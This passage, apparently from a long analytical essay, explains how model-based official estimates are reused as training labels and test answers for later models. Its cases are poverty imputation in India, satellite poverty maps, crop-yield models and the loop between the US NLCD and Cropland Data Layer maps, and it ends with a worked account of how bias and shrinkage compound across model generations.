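The same technique can fill in a missing year. An analyst estimates how spending relates to household characteristics in one survey, then uses that relation to predict spending in a later survey that has no spending data or has a different kind. Statisticians call this survey-to-survey imputation. It assumes that a household with a given size, schooling and set of possessions still spends what such a household used to spend. Researchers can test prediction models of this type by hiding data they already have. *Predicting Poverty* (Verme 2025) removed known incomes from a complete dataset in various patterns and compared the predicted poverty rates with the true one. When a country has no recent spending data, researchers can't run this kind of test, and the assumption goes unchecked until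 somebody collects more.

India's government published no consumption survey for the years between 2011–12 and 2022–23. For much of that gap, the World Bank used a private survey, the Consumer Pyramids Household Survey (Data For India, *Changes in the World Bank's measurement of poverty in India*). This survey measured spending differently from the official one and may have reached too few poor households. In 2022 two World Bank economists, Sutirtha Sinha Roy and Roy van der Weide, reweighted its sample and converted its spending data into estimates of what the official survey would have found. They estimated that extreme poverty, then defined as living on less than $1.90 a day, fell from 22.5 per cent in 2011 to 10.2 per cent in 2019.

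When the official survey resumed, poverty in India looked far lower. In April 2025 the World Bank estimated that it had fallen from 16.2 per cent in 2011–12 to 2.3 per cent in 2022–23, at a line of $2.15 a day (Himanshu, *The World Bank's revision of its poverty estimates is befuddling*, 2025). Six weeks later the Bank raised its line to $3, which changed the estimates to 27.1 per cent in 2011–12 and 5.3 per cent, or about 75 million people, in 2022–23 (The Week, *Extreme poverty in India down to 5.3 pc in 2022-23 World Bank*, 2025).

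The imputed figure of 10.2 per cent cannot be fairly compared with 2.3 per cent, because the newer estimates also put poverty in 2011 lower than the older ones did. The main reason is a change in how interviewers ask about spending. The old method asked people to recall their spending over one uniform period. The new one uses a shorter period for things they buy often, so people report more of what they spent. India's Press Information Bureau, the government's information service, says that this change alone lowers the 2011–12 rate from 22.9 to 16.22 per cent at the $2.15 line.

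The imputed 2019 figure of 10.2 per cent is 7.9 points above the survey's 2022–23 figure. If the new questions lower the rate by the same 6.7 points in any year, they explain roughly 85 per cent of this gap. If they lower it by the same proportion, a little under a third, the 2019 figure falls to about 7.2 per cent and they explain less than 40 per cent of the gap. Which assumption is closer depends on how many people were just below the poverty line in 2019, which the published rates don't show. The rest of the gap includes real change over three years, a period that included the pandemic.

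The new survey differed from the old one in its item coverage, sample design and fieldwork as well as its questions, and The India Forum's *The Great Indian Poverty Debate* lists poverty estimates for 2022–23 that range from 2.4 to 26.4 per cent. The new survey therefore shows that an imputed figure is tied to the questionnaire on which it was based, but not that the imputation failed. A model trained on the imputed years joined to the new survey will learn a fall in poverty that partly reflects a change of questions.

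### Maps from satellites and phones

Maps made from satellite or phone data need much less survey data than survey-to-survey imputation, which still requires a recent survey of some kind. Researchers train a model on places where people were surveyed, then apply it to every grid square or village in the country. Besides night-time light, satellites can provide covariates such as vegetation or patterns that a neural network finds in the images. Phone records can provide the number of calls, the distance people travel and the type of handset they use.

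These maps differ from SAIPE in two ways. They usually show only the model's prediction, which amounts to setting g to zero everywhere, even where the survey interviewed people. The label is also often a wealth or asset index, a score based on housing and possessions, rather than spending. Assets are easier to record than spending, but a family can own a good roof and a television and still be short of food in a given month.

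Governments have used such maps to make decisions. *Poverty Mapping in Off-Census Years* reports that estimates by Guanghua Chi and colleagues, who mapped wealth across all low- and middle-income countries, helped guide the expansion of cash transfers in Nigeria during the COVID-19 pandemic. As Tan and colleagues point out, a map that fits well overall can be less reliable in some places, and a small error near an eligibility threshold can decide whether an area receives help. *Spatial Heterogeneity in Machine Learning-Based Poverty Mapping* (Ru, Tennant and colleagues, 2025) found that models that take location into account were more accurate overall but hardly any better in the areas where earlier models had done badly.

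### The Mexican test

The accuracy of a poverty map is hard to measure because its makers normally compare it with survey estimates for small areas, and the map was needed because those estimates were too imprecise. In *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*, Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez (2023) avoided this problem by treating Mexico's 2015 Intercensal Survey as a complete census, which they could do because it was so large and had income data for so many households. An adapted version of the survey has 3.9 million households in 1,865 municipalities, and the true poverty rate of every municipality in this dataset is known exactly. They drew 500 samples from it like those an ordinary survey would produce, made poverty maps from each, and compared the maps with the true rates.

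The World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?* tests gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that builds a prediction in many small steps, each of which corrects some of the error left by the steps before. The covariates were municipal averages from the census, publicly available map data, or both. With good covariates, the method rivalled traditional maps, which need individual census records. With only the public map data, which is closest to how most researchers make machine-learning poverty maps, it performed poorly against the true rates. It also did no better than traditional methods in simulations of choosing which places should get aid. According to the paper, the quality of the data matters as much as the method.

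Corral Rodas and colleagues also found that the usual validation can mislead people about which of several maps is best. This may matter more for successor models than their other finding, because a researcher who used that validation to choose a map as a source of labels could easily choose the wrong one. Most papers report R² against the survey's direct estimates. If the true poverty rates of municipalities and the survey's sampling error both have a standard deviation of 15 points, half of the variation in the direct estimates is noise, and a model that got every true rate exactly right would score an R² of only about 0.5. The score can also be too high. Many papers calculate R² as a squared correlation, which doesn't change if the model's estimates are all 10 points too high.

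Other work on Mexico is more favourable to satellite data. Newhouse, Merfeld and colleagues, in *Small Area Estimation of Monetary Poverty in Mexico*, found that adding satellite data to a household survey made municipal poverty rates more accurate. In the sampled municipalities, the correlation with the official poverty measure was 0.8 for the survey alone, 0.86 for the survey with satellite data, 0.9 for estimates that used the 2010 census, and only 0.6 for a ready-made asset index, according to a related account, eTrade for all's *How data integration can improve socioeconomic measurement*. These results don't really contradict the test by Corral Rodas and colleagues. Satellite data seem to help when they supplement interviews from the same municipality, but to be a poor substitute when they are the only local information.

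### When the label is already a stand-in

That weak correlation for the asset index raises the question of what the models behind these maps learn. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) examined this question for Sri Lanka. They wanted to rank the country's 13,985 smallest administrative units from poorest to richest. Their label was an asset index from the 2012 census. To calculate it, they took 109 variables on housing, possessions and population, dropped the redundant ones, and found the single combination that captured the most variation. The covariates came from 2013 phone records, satellite images and public maps.

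The best model reproduced the index well. It identified 83 per cent of the units in the index's poorest quarter, while a simple ranking by night-time light identified 45 per cent. Performance varied widely between provinces, though. In a separate test, the team left out one province at a time and trained the model on the rest. The model then identified 94 per cent of the poorest quarter in Western Province, which includes the capital, and 46 per cent in Northern Province, where much of the civil war took place.

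The 83 per cent may be somewhat too high, because the records don't show whether the neural network that processed the satellite images was trained on the labels of the test areas.

The team then checked the asset index against the poverty headcount, the share of people whose consumption is below the poverty line. Sri Lanka's statistical office and the World Bank had published this measure for 331 larger divisions. The index identified 17 of the 25 poorest divisions by headcount, compared with about two expected by chance. A satellite or phone model that reproduced the index perfectly would miss the same eight divisions that the index missed.

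The headcount is also a model estimate, with errors of its own. It combines the 2012 census with a household survey, much as Elbers and his co-authors proposed. It also shares census data with the asset index, which may make the two agree more than they should. When they disagree about a division, these data can't show which is right. The satellite map therefore approximates a proxy for consumption, and the only available check on that proxy is another model's output.

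To train the model, Algama and colleagues labelled a unit as poor if its index was below a fixed cut-off. All 1,925 units labelled poor were rural. Sri Lanka has poor people in its cities too, but the labels gave the model no examples of a poor urban unit to learn from. Algama and colleagues warn against reading the result as an absence of urban poverty.

### Crop yields

In 1988, George Battese, Rachel Harter and Wayne Fuller published the first small-area model to work with individual survey units, according to *Small Area Estimation for Poverty Mapping*. It used a farm survey and satellite data to estimate the area under corn and soybeans in American counties. Estimating yield, the amount harvested per hectare, is harder because two fields can look equally green in July and produce different harvests. Canada, the United States and India all use models in their official yield estimates,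 but differ mainly in how much they still rely on measurement.

In 2016, Statistics Canada replaced its annual September survey of farmers' expected harvests with a model. The model uses a weekly satellite index of how green the cropland is in each agricultural region, along with temperature and rainfall records. It is trained to predict the yields that farmers reported in past surveys, going back to the late 1980s. For each crop and region, the agency selects the few covariates that best predicted past yields and fits a regression that limits the influence of unusual years. It then enters the current season's data, averages the predicted yields, weighting each region by its area under the crop, and multiplies by the harvested area to get production.

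The agency judged the model by how closely its estimates matched the results of the November survey, which asks farmers what they harvested. It kept the survey, and the survey results replace the model's estimates as the final figures. This arrangement is sensible because farmers still supply a new label every year and a bad prediction lasts only a few months.

The US Department of Agriculture kept its county survey of farmers and, from about the 2020 crop year, added a Bayesian model to produce the official county estimates. Previously, a board of specialists had used their judgement to weigh the survey against other evidence. The model is closely related to Fay and Herriot's. It treats a county's true yield as the sum of a prediction from covariates and two unexplained parts, one shared with neighbouring counties in the same agricultural district and one specific to the county. The estimate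 is close to the county's survey result where many farmers respond and closer to the prediction where few do. Like WorldPop's bottom-up population models, the model gives a range of probable values with each estimate. The statisticians also make the county estimates consistent with the state's official figure. Researchers often use both kinds of estimate as labels.

India's national crop insurance scheme pays farmers when the average yield in their area falls below a threshold, and modelled yields now count towards that average. Officials traditionally measure yields with crop-cutting experiments, in which they harvest a small marked plot in a randomly chosen field and weigh the crop. The work is slow, and insurers and states often dispute the results. In 2023 the government introduced YES-TECH, which estimates yields from satellite and weather data, starting with rice and wheat. Its methods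 range from simulations of plant growth to machine learning. The modelled yield gets a weight of at least 30 per cent in the official figure, and crop cuts make up the rest.

Suppose the threshold is 2,000 kilograms per hectare, the crop cuts average 1,600 and the model estimates 2,000. The crop cuts alone would give farmers 20 per cent of the insured sum. The blended yield is 0.7 × 1,600 + 0.3 × 2,000 = 1,720, which gives them 14 per cent. If the crop cuts were right, farmers lose almost a third of their payment because of the model. If officials had chosen poor plots for the cuts, the model has corrected an overpayment. The model's minimum weight of 30 per cent is also the same however many crop cuts an area has. The Fay–Herriot formula gives the model that weight only if its error variance is about 2.3 times that of the crop cuts, and there is no reason to expect that ratio everywhere.

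When India's cabinet extended the insurance scheme in January 2025, the government said that it would phase out crop-cutting experiments as YES-TECH spread, and that Madhya Pradesh already relied entirely on technology for its yield estimates. Without crop cuts, a state has no new measurements for retraining the models or detecting their errors. The threshold below which a yield counts as a loss is based on the average of the best five of the previous seven years' yields. As modelled yields enter that record, they will help set the threshold for later modelled yields.

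## Official estimates used to train and test later models

India's crop insurance scheme adds modelled yields to the record that will set its later thresholds. Two US agencies have an older and much better documented arrangement, in which each has trained its map of the country's land partly on the other's. Both publish their methods, so readers can trace an error from one map to the other and back.

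### Two maps of the same land

The Cropland Data Layer comes from the National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS), the statistical agency of the Department of Agriculture. It divides the lower 48 states into small squares, or pixels, and assigns each to one of more than 100 categories, such as corn, winter wheat or evergreen forest. The pixels are now 10 metres across, down from 30 in maps up to and including 2023.

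The US Geological Survey (USGS) and its partner agencies produce the National Land Cover Database (NLCD). Two of its 16 categories, cultivated crops and pasture/hay, are farmland. According to *Thematic accuracy assessment of the NLCD 2019 land cover* (2023), other official figures depend on the database, including the greenhouse gas estimates that the United States reports to the United Nations each year.

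Both maps are model-based estimates. A program learns from labelled pixels what each category looks like in satellite images, then assigns a category to every other pixel. For crops, NASS gets its labels from farmers enrolled in programmes of the Farm Service Agency, another part of the department. The farmers report each season what they are growing and where, and the Farm Service Agency keeps digital boundaries of their fields. These records contain almost nothing about forests, towns or wetlands. For those, according to USDA NASS's *Cropland Data Layers*, NASS samples pixels from the most current NLCD and uses the NLCD category as the label. NASS says no other source is large enough.

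The same document describes this under the heading "Ground truth". NASS also uses NLCD to check the result. It sets aside separate pixels for the check, but again treats whatever NLCD shows for a non-crop pixel as the right answer. If NLCD wrongly shows a golf course as pasture, the check counts pasture on the crop map as correct and developed land as an error. NASS says that the accuracy of its non-crop categories depends entirely on NLCD, and it advises people who study those categories to use NLCD instead.

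NLCD products also serve as covariates. The 2025 crop map used NLCD layers for tree canopy and for hard surfaces such as roads and roofs. Where those layers share mistakes with the NLCD labels, the model can learn the mistakes more easily. In some states, past crop maps have also served as covariates for new ones, which creates a shorter loop within a single programme.

This arrangement dates from 2006. Before that, NASS trained the map on its June survey, in which interviewers visited randomly chosen areas of land and asked farmers what they had planted. Analysts classified the non-crop land by eye. The change gave NASS far more crop labels and replaced the analysts' judgement of non-crop land with another model's output.

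### How the crop map supplied labels for NLCD

Labels have also gone from the crop map to NLCD. The 2016 edition of NLCD, which came out in 2019, mapped the country for seven years between 2001 and 2016. It needed huge numbers of labelled pixels for each year, and its makers chose them mostly by rule. According to *Overall Methodology Design for the United States National Land Cover Database 2016* (2019), a pixel became a label for cultivated crops in 2016 only if it met five conditions:

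1. NLCD 2011, the previous edition, showed it as farmland.
2. The 2016 Cropland Data Layer showed it as a cultivated crop.
3. The Cultivated Layer, which NASS derives from its crop maps, showed it as cultivated in most years from 2009 to 2015.
4. A long-term layer built by the NLCD team showed it as probable farmland between 1986 and 2016.
5. The national wetland inventory did not show it as wetland.

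These five sources are not all independent. The 2016 crop map and the Cultivated Layer both come from NASS, and the NLCD team used the Cultivated Layer as an input to its own long-term layer. NLCD 2011 is the product the new edition was meant to improve. Only the wetland inventory comes from outside the two programmes.

Agreement between maps is much weaker evidence when one map was trained on the other. Suppose two maps each show crops on 10 per cent of the land that has none. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1 per cent of that land, so requiring them to agree removes nine-tenths of the errors. If the second map copied its mistakes from the first, both are wrong on the same 10 per cent, and requiring agreement removes none. The real case for crops is closer to the first, because NASS has farmers' reports and doesn't need NLCD to locate corn.

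The rules also limited which places could supply labels. Suppose a farmer first ploughed up a piece of grassland in 2012. NLCD 2011 shows grassland there, so the pixel can't become a crop label for 2016, even if the crop map has correctly shown corn there every year since. The team also barred such pixels from serving as labels for any other category. This was a sensible way to avoid doubtful labels, but it meant that the program's crop examples came mainly from long-established fields, with few from new ones.

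For most other categories, too, a pixel needed support from NLCD 2011. It became a label for open water in 2016, for instance, only if NLCD 2011 showed water, the 2016 satellite images showed water and a separate test found no change between the two years. The team took developed land directly from earlier editions, without requiring a second source, because it assumed that towns don't shrink. It kept that land in the initial version of the new map whatever category the program had assigned.

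The team then worked backwards in time, using the finished 2016 classification to help select labels for 2011, the 2011 classification for 2006, and the 2006 classification for 2001. For the years in between, it used the classifications from the years on either side. This makes the series more consistent, so that undisturbed forest isn't mapped as shrubland one year and as forest again later. But a mistake in the 2016 classification can also carry over into the maps of earlier years.

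### One pixel's route

When a farmer reports a field as corn in 2016, NASS trains on the report, and its crop map shows corn. The map helps a pixel in that field become a crop label for NLCD 2016. NASS ignores NLCD's cultivated-crop category when it selects labels for its next map, so it does not train that map on the NLCD label.

Pasture labels can pass from NASS's crop map to NLCD and back. Since the 2013 crop map, NASS has taken its grass and pasture labels from NLCD instead of the farm records, merging NLCD's grassland and pasture categories into one. The NLCD 2016 team selected its pasture and hay labels from the same sources as its crop labels, by similar rules.

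Consider a hypothetical meadow that had grown over with shrubs by 2011, but which NLCD 2011 still showed as pasture.

1. NASS makes its 2016 crop map while NLCD 2011 is the current edition. It samples this pixel, or others with the same mistake, as examples of grass and pasture. The program learns that overgrown meadows are pasture and maps this one accordingly.
2. The NLCD team compares its 2011 edition with the 2016 crop map, and both show pasture. If none of the other layers rules the pixel out, it becomes a pasture label for NLCD 2016.
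3. A program trained on such labels maps the meadow as pasture in 2016. That classification then helps to select the labels for 2011 and, through them, for 2006 and 2001.
4. NASS makes its 2019 crop map with the newly published NLCD 2016 as its source of non-crop labels. The meadow is available once more as an example of pasture.

The producers' documents support each of these links, but they don't show how many wrong pixels have passed through the whole loop. An error can be lost at any step. NASS uses only a sample of NLCD pixels, and each new map also uses new satellite images. If most overgrown meadows are labeled correctly, a program will probably learn to map them correctly, including the few that were mislabeled. The errors most likely to survive are therefore those that NLCD makes consistently for a whole type of land. Grass may be one such type, since NASS says that its own grass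 and pasture categories have always had very low accuracy. Satellite images of this resolution can't easily separate a grazed field from other kinds of grass.

### From NLCD 2001 to the 2025 crop map

The first aim NLCD's producers listed for the 2016 edition was to correct "base errors that have persisted from the original NLCD 2001 land cover product". They wrote that later editions had carried these errors forward wherever the land had not changed. If NLCD 2001 showed a stand of trees as shrubland, for example, and nothing happened to the trees, the mistake could remain in 2006 and 2011. Keeping the old category was enough to preserve the error, even if no program had learned it. This is the clearest documented case of errors surviving repeated publication, though the statement gives no figure for how much land was affected. It also shows that a producer can find such errors and try to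 remove them.

In October 2024, USGS replaced the periodic editions with Annual NLCD, which maps every year since 1985. The June 2026 release added 2025, the 41st year in the series, according to USGS's *Latest Annual NLCD 1.2 Release Adds 2025 Data* (2026). Neural networks now produce the maps, using training labels from the 2019 and 2021 editions of the older NLCD.

Fleckenstein, Wellington and colleagues (2026) describe the prototype in *A framework for integrating spatiotemporal deep learning methods with landsat*. One group of networks estimates the land cover in each year's images from Landsat, the US government's long-running series of satellites. A second group compares the estimates across years and adjusts them so that land doesn't appear to change category and then change back for no reason. This should remove errors that appear in only some years, but it probably won't remove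 an error that appears every year, because a meadow that the first networks always map as pasture looks like a stable pasture. USGS also publishes the probability that the system assigned to each pixel's final category (USGS, *Annual NLCD Collection 1.2 Land Cover Confidence*, 2026).

The 2025 crop map, which NASS released in February 2026, lists NLCD 2024 as the source of its non-crop labels. The older NLCD ended with the 2021 edition, so NLCD 2024 comes from the new networks. The documented links therefore run from the 2016 crop map to NLCD 2016, then through the 2019 and 2021 editions to Annual NLCD, and finally to the 2025 crop map.

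### Farmers' reports and official acreage

The crop half of the loop gets new information each season from farmers' reports. NASS warns that these reports are not a random sample of the land and over-represent crops covered by federal subsidies. It fills some of the gaps with local records, such as state surveys of orchards and vineyards in California and Washington.

NASS tests the crop categories against farmers' reports that it kept out of training. Overall accuracy was between 79.6 and 82.3 per cent every year from 2016 to 2023, then fell to 77.5 per cent in 2024 and 75.4 per cent in 2025. In 2024 NASS changed the size of the pixels, the type of model and the way it draws the test sample. These changes explain the fall better than a model getting worse as it trains on its own output, because the labels for these categories come from farmers, not from NLCD. Many of the errors may also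 not matter to NLCD, since a field of barley mapped as wheat still counts correctly as cultivated land.

One official purpose of the crop map is to give supplementary estimates of crop area to the Agricultural Statistics Board, which sets the department's published figures. NASS gets these estimates from a regression that relates the area on the map to the area that farmers report in its surveys, rather than by counting pixels. For example, if the map shows 90 acres of corn for every 100 that farmers report in the surveyed places, and 45,000 acres in a whole county, the corrected estimate for the county is about 50,000 acres.

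According to NASS, pixel counts are usually too low. It publishes them for every county with a warning that they are raw counts, not official estimates. The official acreage includes a correction that the downloadable map lacks, so a researcher who trains a model on the map, or adds up its pixels, gets the uncorrected 45,000.

### The 8,360-plot reference sample

Nobody files a yearly report on forests or shrubland, so USGS instead checks NLCD against a reference sample, a set of plots labelled independently of the map. *NLCD Reference & Validation*, from MRLC, the group of federal agencies behind NLCD, describes a sample of 8,360 plots, each 30 metres by 30 metres.

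The team chose the first 5,000 plots by simple random selection. Interpreters labelled these before the maps were finished, according to USGS's *Spatial Distributions of Reference Sample*, so the maps could not have influenced the labels. The team planned to add another 5,000 plots once the maps existed, but the published sample has 3,360 more. Some of those are also random, while others come from particular map categories, because a purely random sample contains too few plots of rare land types and changed land.

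A sample like this needs weighting, so the analysts in the 2019 assessment calculated accuracy separately for each group of plots and averaged the results in proportion to the land each group covers. Suppose forest covers 80 per cent of an area and the map is right on 90 per cent of the forest plots, while wetland covers the other 20 per cent and the map is right on 60 per cent of the wetland plots. The overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 per cent. An unweighted calculation using equal numbers of forest and wetland plots would give 75 per cent.

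Interpreters gave each plot a category for every year from 1984 to 2023, producing 334,400 records, according to USGS. They looked at how the plot's appearance changed over time in Landsat images, and at sharper images where these existed. They recorded the most likely category and could add an alternate if, for example, a field might be either pasture or natural grassland.

With its 16 categories merged into broad ones such as forest or developed land, Annual NLCD matched one of the two labels on 83 per cent of the land on average. For 2023 it was 82.75 per cent, with a standard error of 0.42 points. USGS's *Annual National Land Cover Database (NLCD) Collection 1.0 Validation Tables* (2025) list the map's category and the interpreter's for each plot and year, so readers can calculate the accuracy of individual categories.

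Assessments of earlier editions found that NLCD consistently showed too much open developed land, a category that includes parks and large gardens. USGS's *National Land Cover Database (NLCD) 2001 Accuracy Assessment Points Conterminous United States* reports that a category tended to be more accurate in regions where it was common. The results were worst for change. *Thematic accuracy assessment of the National Land Cover Database (NLCD2021)* (Wickham, Stehman and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy for most types of change between 2016 and 2021 was below 50 per cent. For a typical type of change, fewer than half of the pixels mapped as having changed in that way had really done so, and the map missed more than half of the real cases. A model trained to detect change from these labels would often learn from wrong examples.

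The reference sample measures errors but doesn't remove them from the training labels. USGS has used the results to improve its methods between editions. But the interpreters work largely from the same Landsat images as the model. If young forest and shrubland look alike in those images, the interpreter and the model may make the same mistake, and the mistake will count as agreement.

### Have the errors grown?

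If errors built up each time official estimates were used to train a later model, later editions of NLCD should be less accurate than earlier ones. Interpreters have checked most editions for USGS, and three recent assessments report accuracy for the full set of categories under two rules. The stricter rule counts a pixel as correct only if the map matches the interpreter's first choice, and the looser rule also accepts the alternate. The figures for the 2016 edition are from USGS's *National Land Cover Database (NLCD) 2016 Accuracy Assessment Points Conterminous United States*.

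| NLCD edition | Matches first choice | Matches first choice or alternate |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 72% | 86% |
| 2019 | 77.5% | 87.1% |
| 2021 | 73% | 89% |

USGS gives a single accuracy figure of 78.7 per cent for the 2001 edition. Accuracy has risen slightly under the looser rule, and rose and then fell under the stricter one, so these figures don't show a steady decline.

Comparing the 2016 and 2019 editions is also difficult. Both include a map of 2016, and the newer one scored 5 points higher for that year, equivalent to mapping about 390,000 more square kilometres of land correctly. But the gain disappeared under the looser rule. Interpreters recorded an alternate category for 63 per cent of the pixels in the earlier assessment and 43 per cent in the later one, so some of the improvement may come from a change in how they labelled ambiguous land.

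Annual NLCD's accuracy for broad categories is 83 per cent, compared with the 89 per cent that Wickham and colleagues report for the 2021 edition, with alternates accepted in both cases. The two assessments used different plots and procedures, so the gap does not show that Annual NLCD is less accurate. Interpreters relied mainly on high-resolution images in Google Earth for the older editions, and mainly on Landsat for Annual NLCD.

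Fleckenstein and colleagues made a fairer comparison by checking the old and new maps against the same 1,925 randomly chosen plots in five parts of the country. The prototype agreed with the interpreters on 72.1 per cent, and the older NLCD did so on 71.1 per cent. Each figure has a margin of more than 1.5 points, so the difference is only weak evidence that the prototype is more accurate. The team also compared the prototype with maps from another USGS project, using that project's simpler categories, and the prototype scored slightly lower, at 83.4 against 84.6 per cent.

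This is the best available evidence on whether errors have grown, and it suggests that they have stayed at about the same level. Networks trained on the older maps were about as accurate as those maps. But the test covered only five areas and a prototype, and it compared only totals. Each system was wrong on about 28 per cent of the plots. If these were mostly the same plots, the networks reproduced the old errors; if not, they corrected many of them and made a similar number of new ones. Counting the plots on which both maps give the same wrong category would show which happened.

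### Labels from NLCD and the crop map

Researchers outside the two agencies also train models on these maps. *ChronoEarth-492K* (2026) is a benchmark for models that use hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of colour. It pairs images from a NASA satellite with the Annual NLCD categories for the same place and year, from 2001 to 2017. These categories are the labels for both training and testing, so a model's score measures how closely it agrees with NLCD.

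The benchmark also excludes images whose labels show too little variety. This makes the task harder, but it probably raises the share of wrong labels, because images with several categories contain more boundaries and NASS has found that pixels at the edges of fields are harder to classify than other pixels.

*Advancing ALS Applications with Large-Scale Pre-training* (2025) used NLCD more cautiously. It trained a model on laser scans of the ground taken from aircraft, and used NLCD 2021 to select scans from many kinds of landscape. Because the published accuracy assessment showed that NLCD's detailed categories were only moderately accurate, the paper first merged them into broad ones. An error in NLCD could make the selected places less varied than intended, but the model is not trained to reproduce that error.

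The Cropland Data Layer has become a source of labels for geospatial foundation models, which learn general patterns from large numbers of unlabelled satellite images before they are trained for a specific task. *Foundation Models for Generalist Geospatial Artificial Intelligence* (Jakubik, Roy and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such model, Prithvi, from IBM and NASA. One of the tests was mapping crops in the United States, with labels from the Cropland Data Layer.

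Those labels have mixed origins. The crop map was trained on farmers' reports for categories such as corn, soybeans and cotton, and on NLCD for categories such as forest, wetland and open water. A "cotton" label is therefore one model away from a farmer's report, while a "wetland" label comes through two models, making Prithvi the third in the chain. Users cannot tell from a label which origin it has.

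The official maps are used to train and test later models, but those models don't appear to be used to make the maps. NASS lists 14 sources for its crop maps, all of which are satellite images, government layers or local field records. None is a foundation model or a benchmark. If either agency began making its maps with a model trained on the crop map or NLCD, without new labels, that would add another closed loop.

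### Yields, population and wealth

Mixed origins are also a problem in crop yield data. *An Open and Large-Scale Dataset for Multi-Modal Climate Change-aware Crop Yield Predictions* (Lin, Guillot and colleagues, 2024) pairs satellite images and weather records with the Department of Agriculture's county yields for 2017 to 2022. The department switched to its Bayesian model partway through this period, so the earlier labels reflect specialists' judgement and the later ones a model's estimate.

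In counties where few farmers answered the survey, a successor model that uses similar covariates could score well on the later labels by reconstructing the official model's prediction, even if it predicted harvests poorly. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects published scores. Researchers' predictions do not feed back into the official county estimates, which the department bases on a new survey each year.

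Researchers may have no measured alternative to estimates of the population in a single grid square. *GeoLLM* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) tested how much geography language models know by giving them a location and information about nearby places, then asking them to rate the location's population density. The correct answers for both training and testing came from WorldPop's grid. A language model could therefore score lower because the grid had put people in the wrong square.

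*GeoLLM* took its wealth labels from the household interviews of the Demographic and Health Surveys, as most satellite wealth maps do. Those labels also have errors, but a model did not produce them. The Sri Lankan poverty map was trained on labels from a census, but the official poverty rates used to check those labels came from a model. In these cases too, no statistical agency has published the new model's output and then trained on it.

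### World Bank figures as an answer key

Official estimates can also serve as the correct answers in a test of factual knowledge. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 language models for national statistics such as population and carbon dioxide emissions and compared the answers with World Bank data on 11 indicators. Error rates were 1.5 times as high for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America.

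The main explanation is probably that language models were trained on less text about African countries, but the official figures used to score their answers also vary in quality between countries. Where a census is old or a survey is missing, the published figure may be an estimate that the Bank later revises, and a language model may have learned an earlier version. For example, when the Bank raised its poverty line in 2025, a language model that gave the previous estimate for India in 2022–23 would have gone from right to wrong only because the official estimate had changed.

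A correct answer can also be misleading. Language models learn from text that repeats the Bank's figures, so the training data and the answer key may contain the same estimate. If they do, a match shows only that the model can reproduce what the Bank published. The estimates pass only from official data to language models as long as nobody uses the models' answers to fill gaps in official data.

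## What happens to errors when predictions become labels

When published estimates become labels, their random noise mostly averages out if the successor model has enough data. Systematic bias passes into the successor, and shrinkage gets worse with each generation. Mathematics and experiments can show how this happens, but finding the size of the effects in a particular official statistic requires new measurements.

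### Noise and bias

Suppose a survey interviews so few households per village that its wealth scores are typically off by 20 points, some too high and some too low. Suppose also that 400 of these villages look alike in satellite images. A later model trained to predict the scores from the images can't learn which scores are too high and which are too low, so it predicts roughly their average for each village. If the errors are unrelated, that average is off by only about 20 ÷ √400, or 1 point.

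Now suppose the labels come from a model that scores every forest village 10 points too low. Averaging doesn't remove this error, because all the forest labels share it. A later model trained on these labels will reproduce the full 10 points if its inputs distinguish forest villages from the others. If they don't, it will spread the error across all the villages. If a fifth of the villages are in forest, its predictions will be about 2 points too low everywhere.

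An error in the labels can bias one later model and only add noise to another, depending on whether the later model's inputs can predict the error. For example, gas flares make a poor area near an oil field look bright at night. If a model overestimates the area's wealth because of this brightness, a later model that also uses night-time light can learn the same error. For a later model that uses only roofs and roads, the error is close to random and mostly averages out.

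Covariates can introduce errors of their own. *Understanding the impact of covariates for trachoma prevalence prediction using geostatistical methods*, a paper on mapping an eye disease, warns that some covariates come from models with their own biases and errors. Published margins of error rarely reflect these. *Global, regional, and national disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) for 359 diseases and injuries*, which presents a large set of health estimates, acknowledges that the estimates could not include the uncertainty of their covariates.

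Predictions can also miss a recent change. AbouZahr, Boerma and Hogan (2017) point out in *Global estimates of country health indicators* that figures extrapolated from past trends cannot detect the effect of a new policy or a sudden deterioration, though people often use them for that purpose. In a country with no data, the modelling assumptions determine the entire trend. Suppose a country began a vaccination programme after its last health survey. A model trained on the predicted figures for later years would find either that vaccination had no effect or that it had the effect the first model assumed.

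### How shrinkage compounds

Let T be the true wealth of a village and P a model's prediction. Assume that P is the average true wealth of all villages with the same covariates. Statisticians call this the conditional mean, and no other prediction from those covariates has a smaller average squared error. Then

T = P + r

where r is the part of the village's wealth that the covariates don't explain. It averages zero among villages with the same prediction, so it is uncorrelated with P, and the variances add up:

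Var(T) = Var(P) + Var(r)

R² is the share of the variance that the model explains, 1 − Var(r) ÷ Var(T). Therefore

Var(P) = R² × Var(T)

A model with an R² of 0.75 produces a map with only three-quarters of the true variance in wealth. Its estimates are too high for poor villages and too low for rich ones, a pattern researchers have measured in satellite poverty maps.

A model can overestimate the wealth of the poorest villages even when it makes the best possible use of its covariates. Suppose true wealth follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The villages that the model puts at −1.5 do have an average wealth of −1.5, but villages whose true wealth is −2 also get an average prediction of −1.5, because the model can't distinguish them from somewhat richer villages with the same covariates.

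Suppose an agency publishes the map, and a second model learns to reproduce it with an R² of 0.9. A third model reproduces the second one's output equally well. If neither model has any new information about true wealth, the R² values multiply. The second model's R² against true wealth is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, and the third's is 0.675 × 0.9, or about 0.61.

| | Reported R² | True R² | Average prediction for villages at −2 | Share of villages below −1 |
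|---|---|---|---|---|
| True wealth | – | – | −2 | 15.9% |
| Model 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −1.5 | 12.4% |
| Model 2 | 0.9 | 0.675 | −1.35 | 11.2% |
| Model 3 | 0.9 | 0.61 | −1.2 | 10.0% |

In a country with 10,000 villages, about 1,590 would qualify for aid that goes to villages below −1. The third model's map would show only about 1,000 villages below that cutoff. The researchers who built the model would still report an R² of 0.9, because they tested it against the second model's output.

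Most of the lost accuracy in this example comes from the first model, which loses 0.25 of R². The two successors together lose another 0.14. If each successor reproduced its predecessor with an R² of only 0.6, the third model's true R² would fall to 0.27, and its map would show fewer than 3 per cent of villages below −1.

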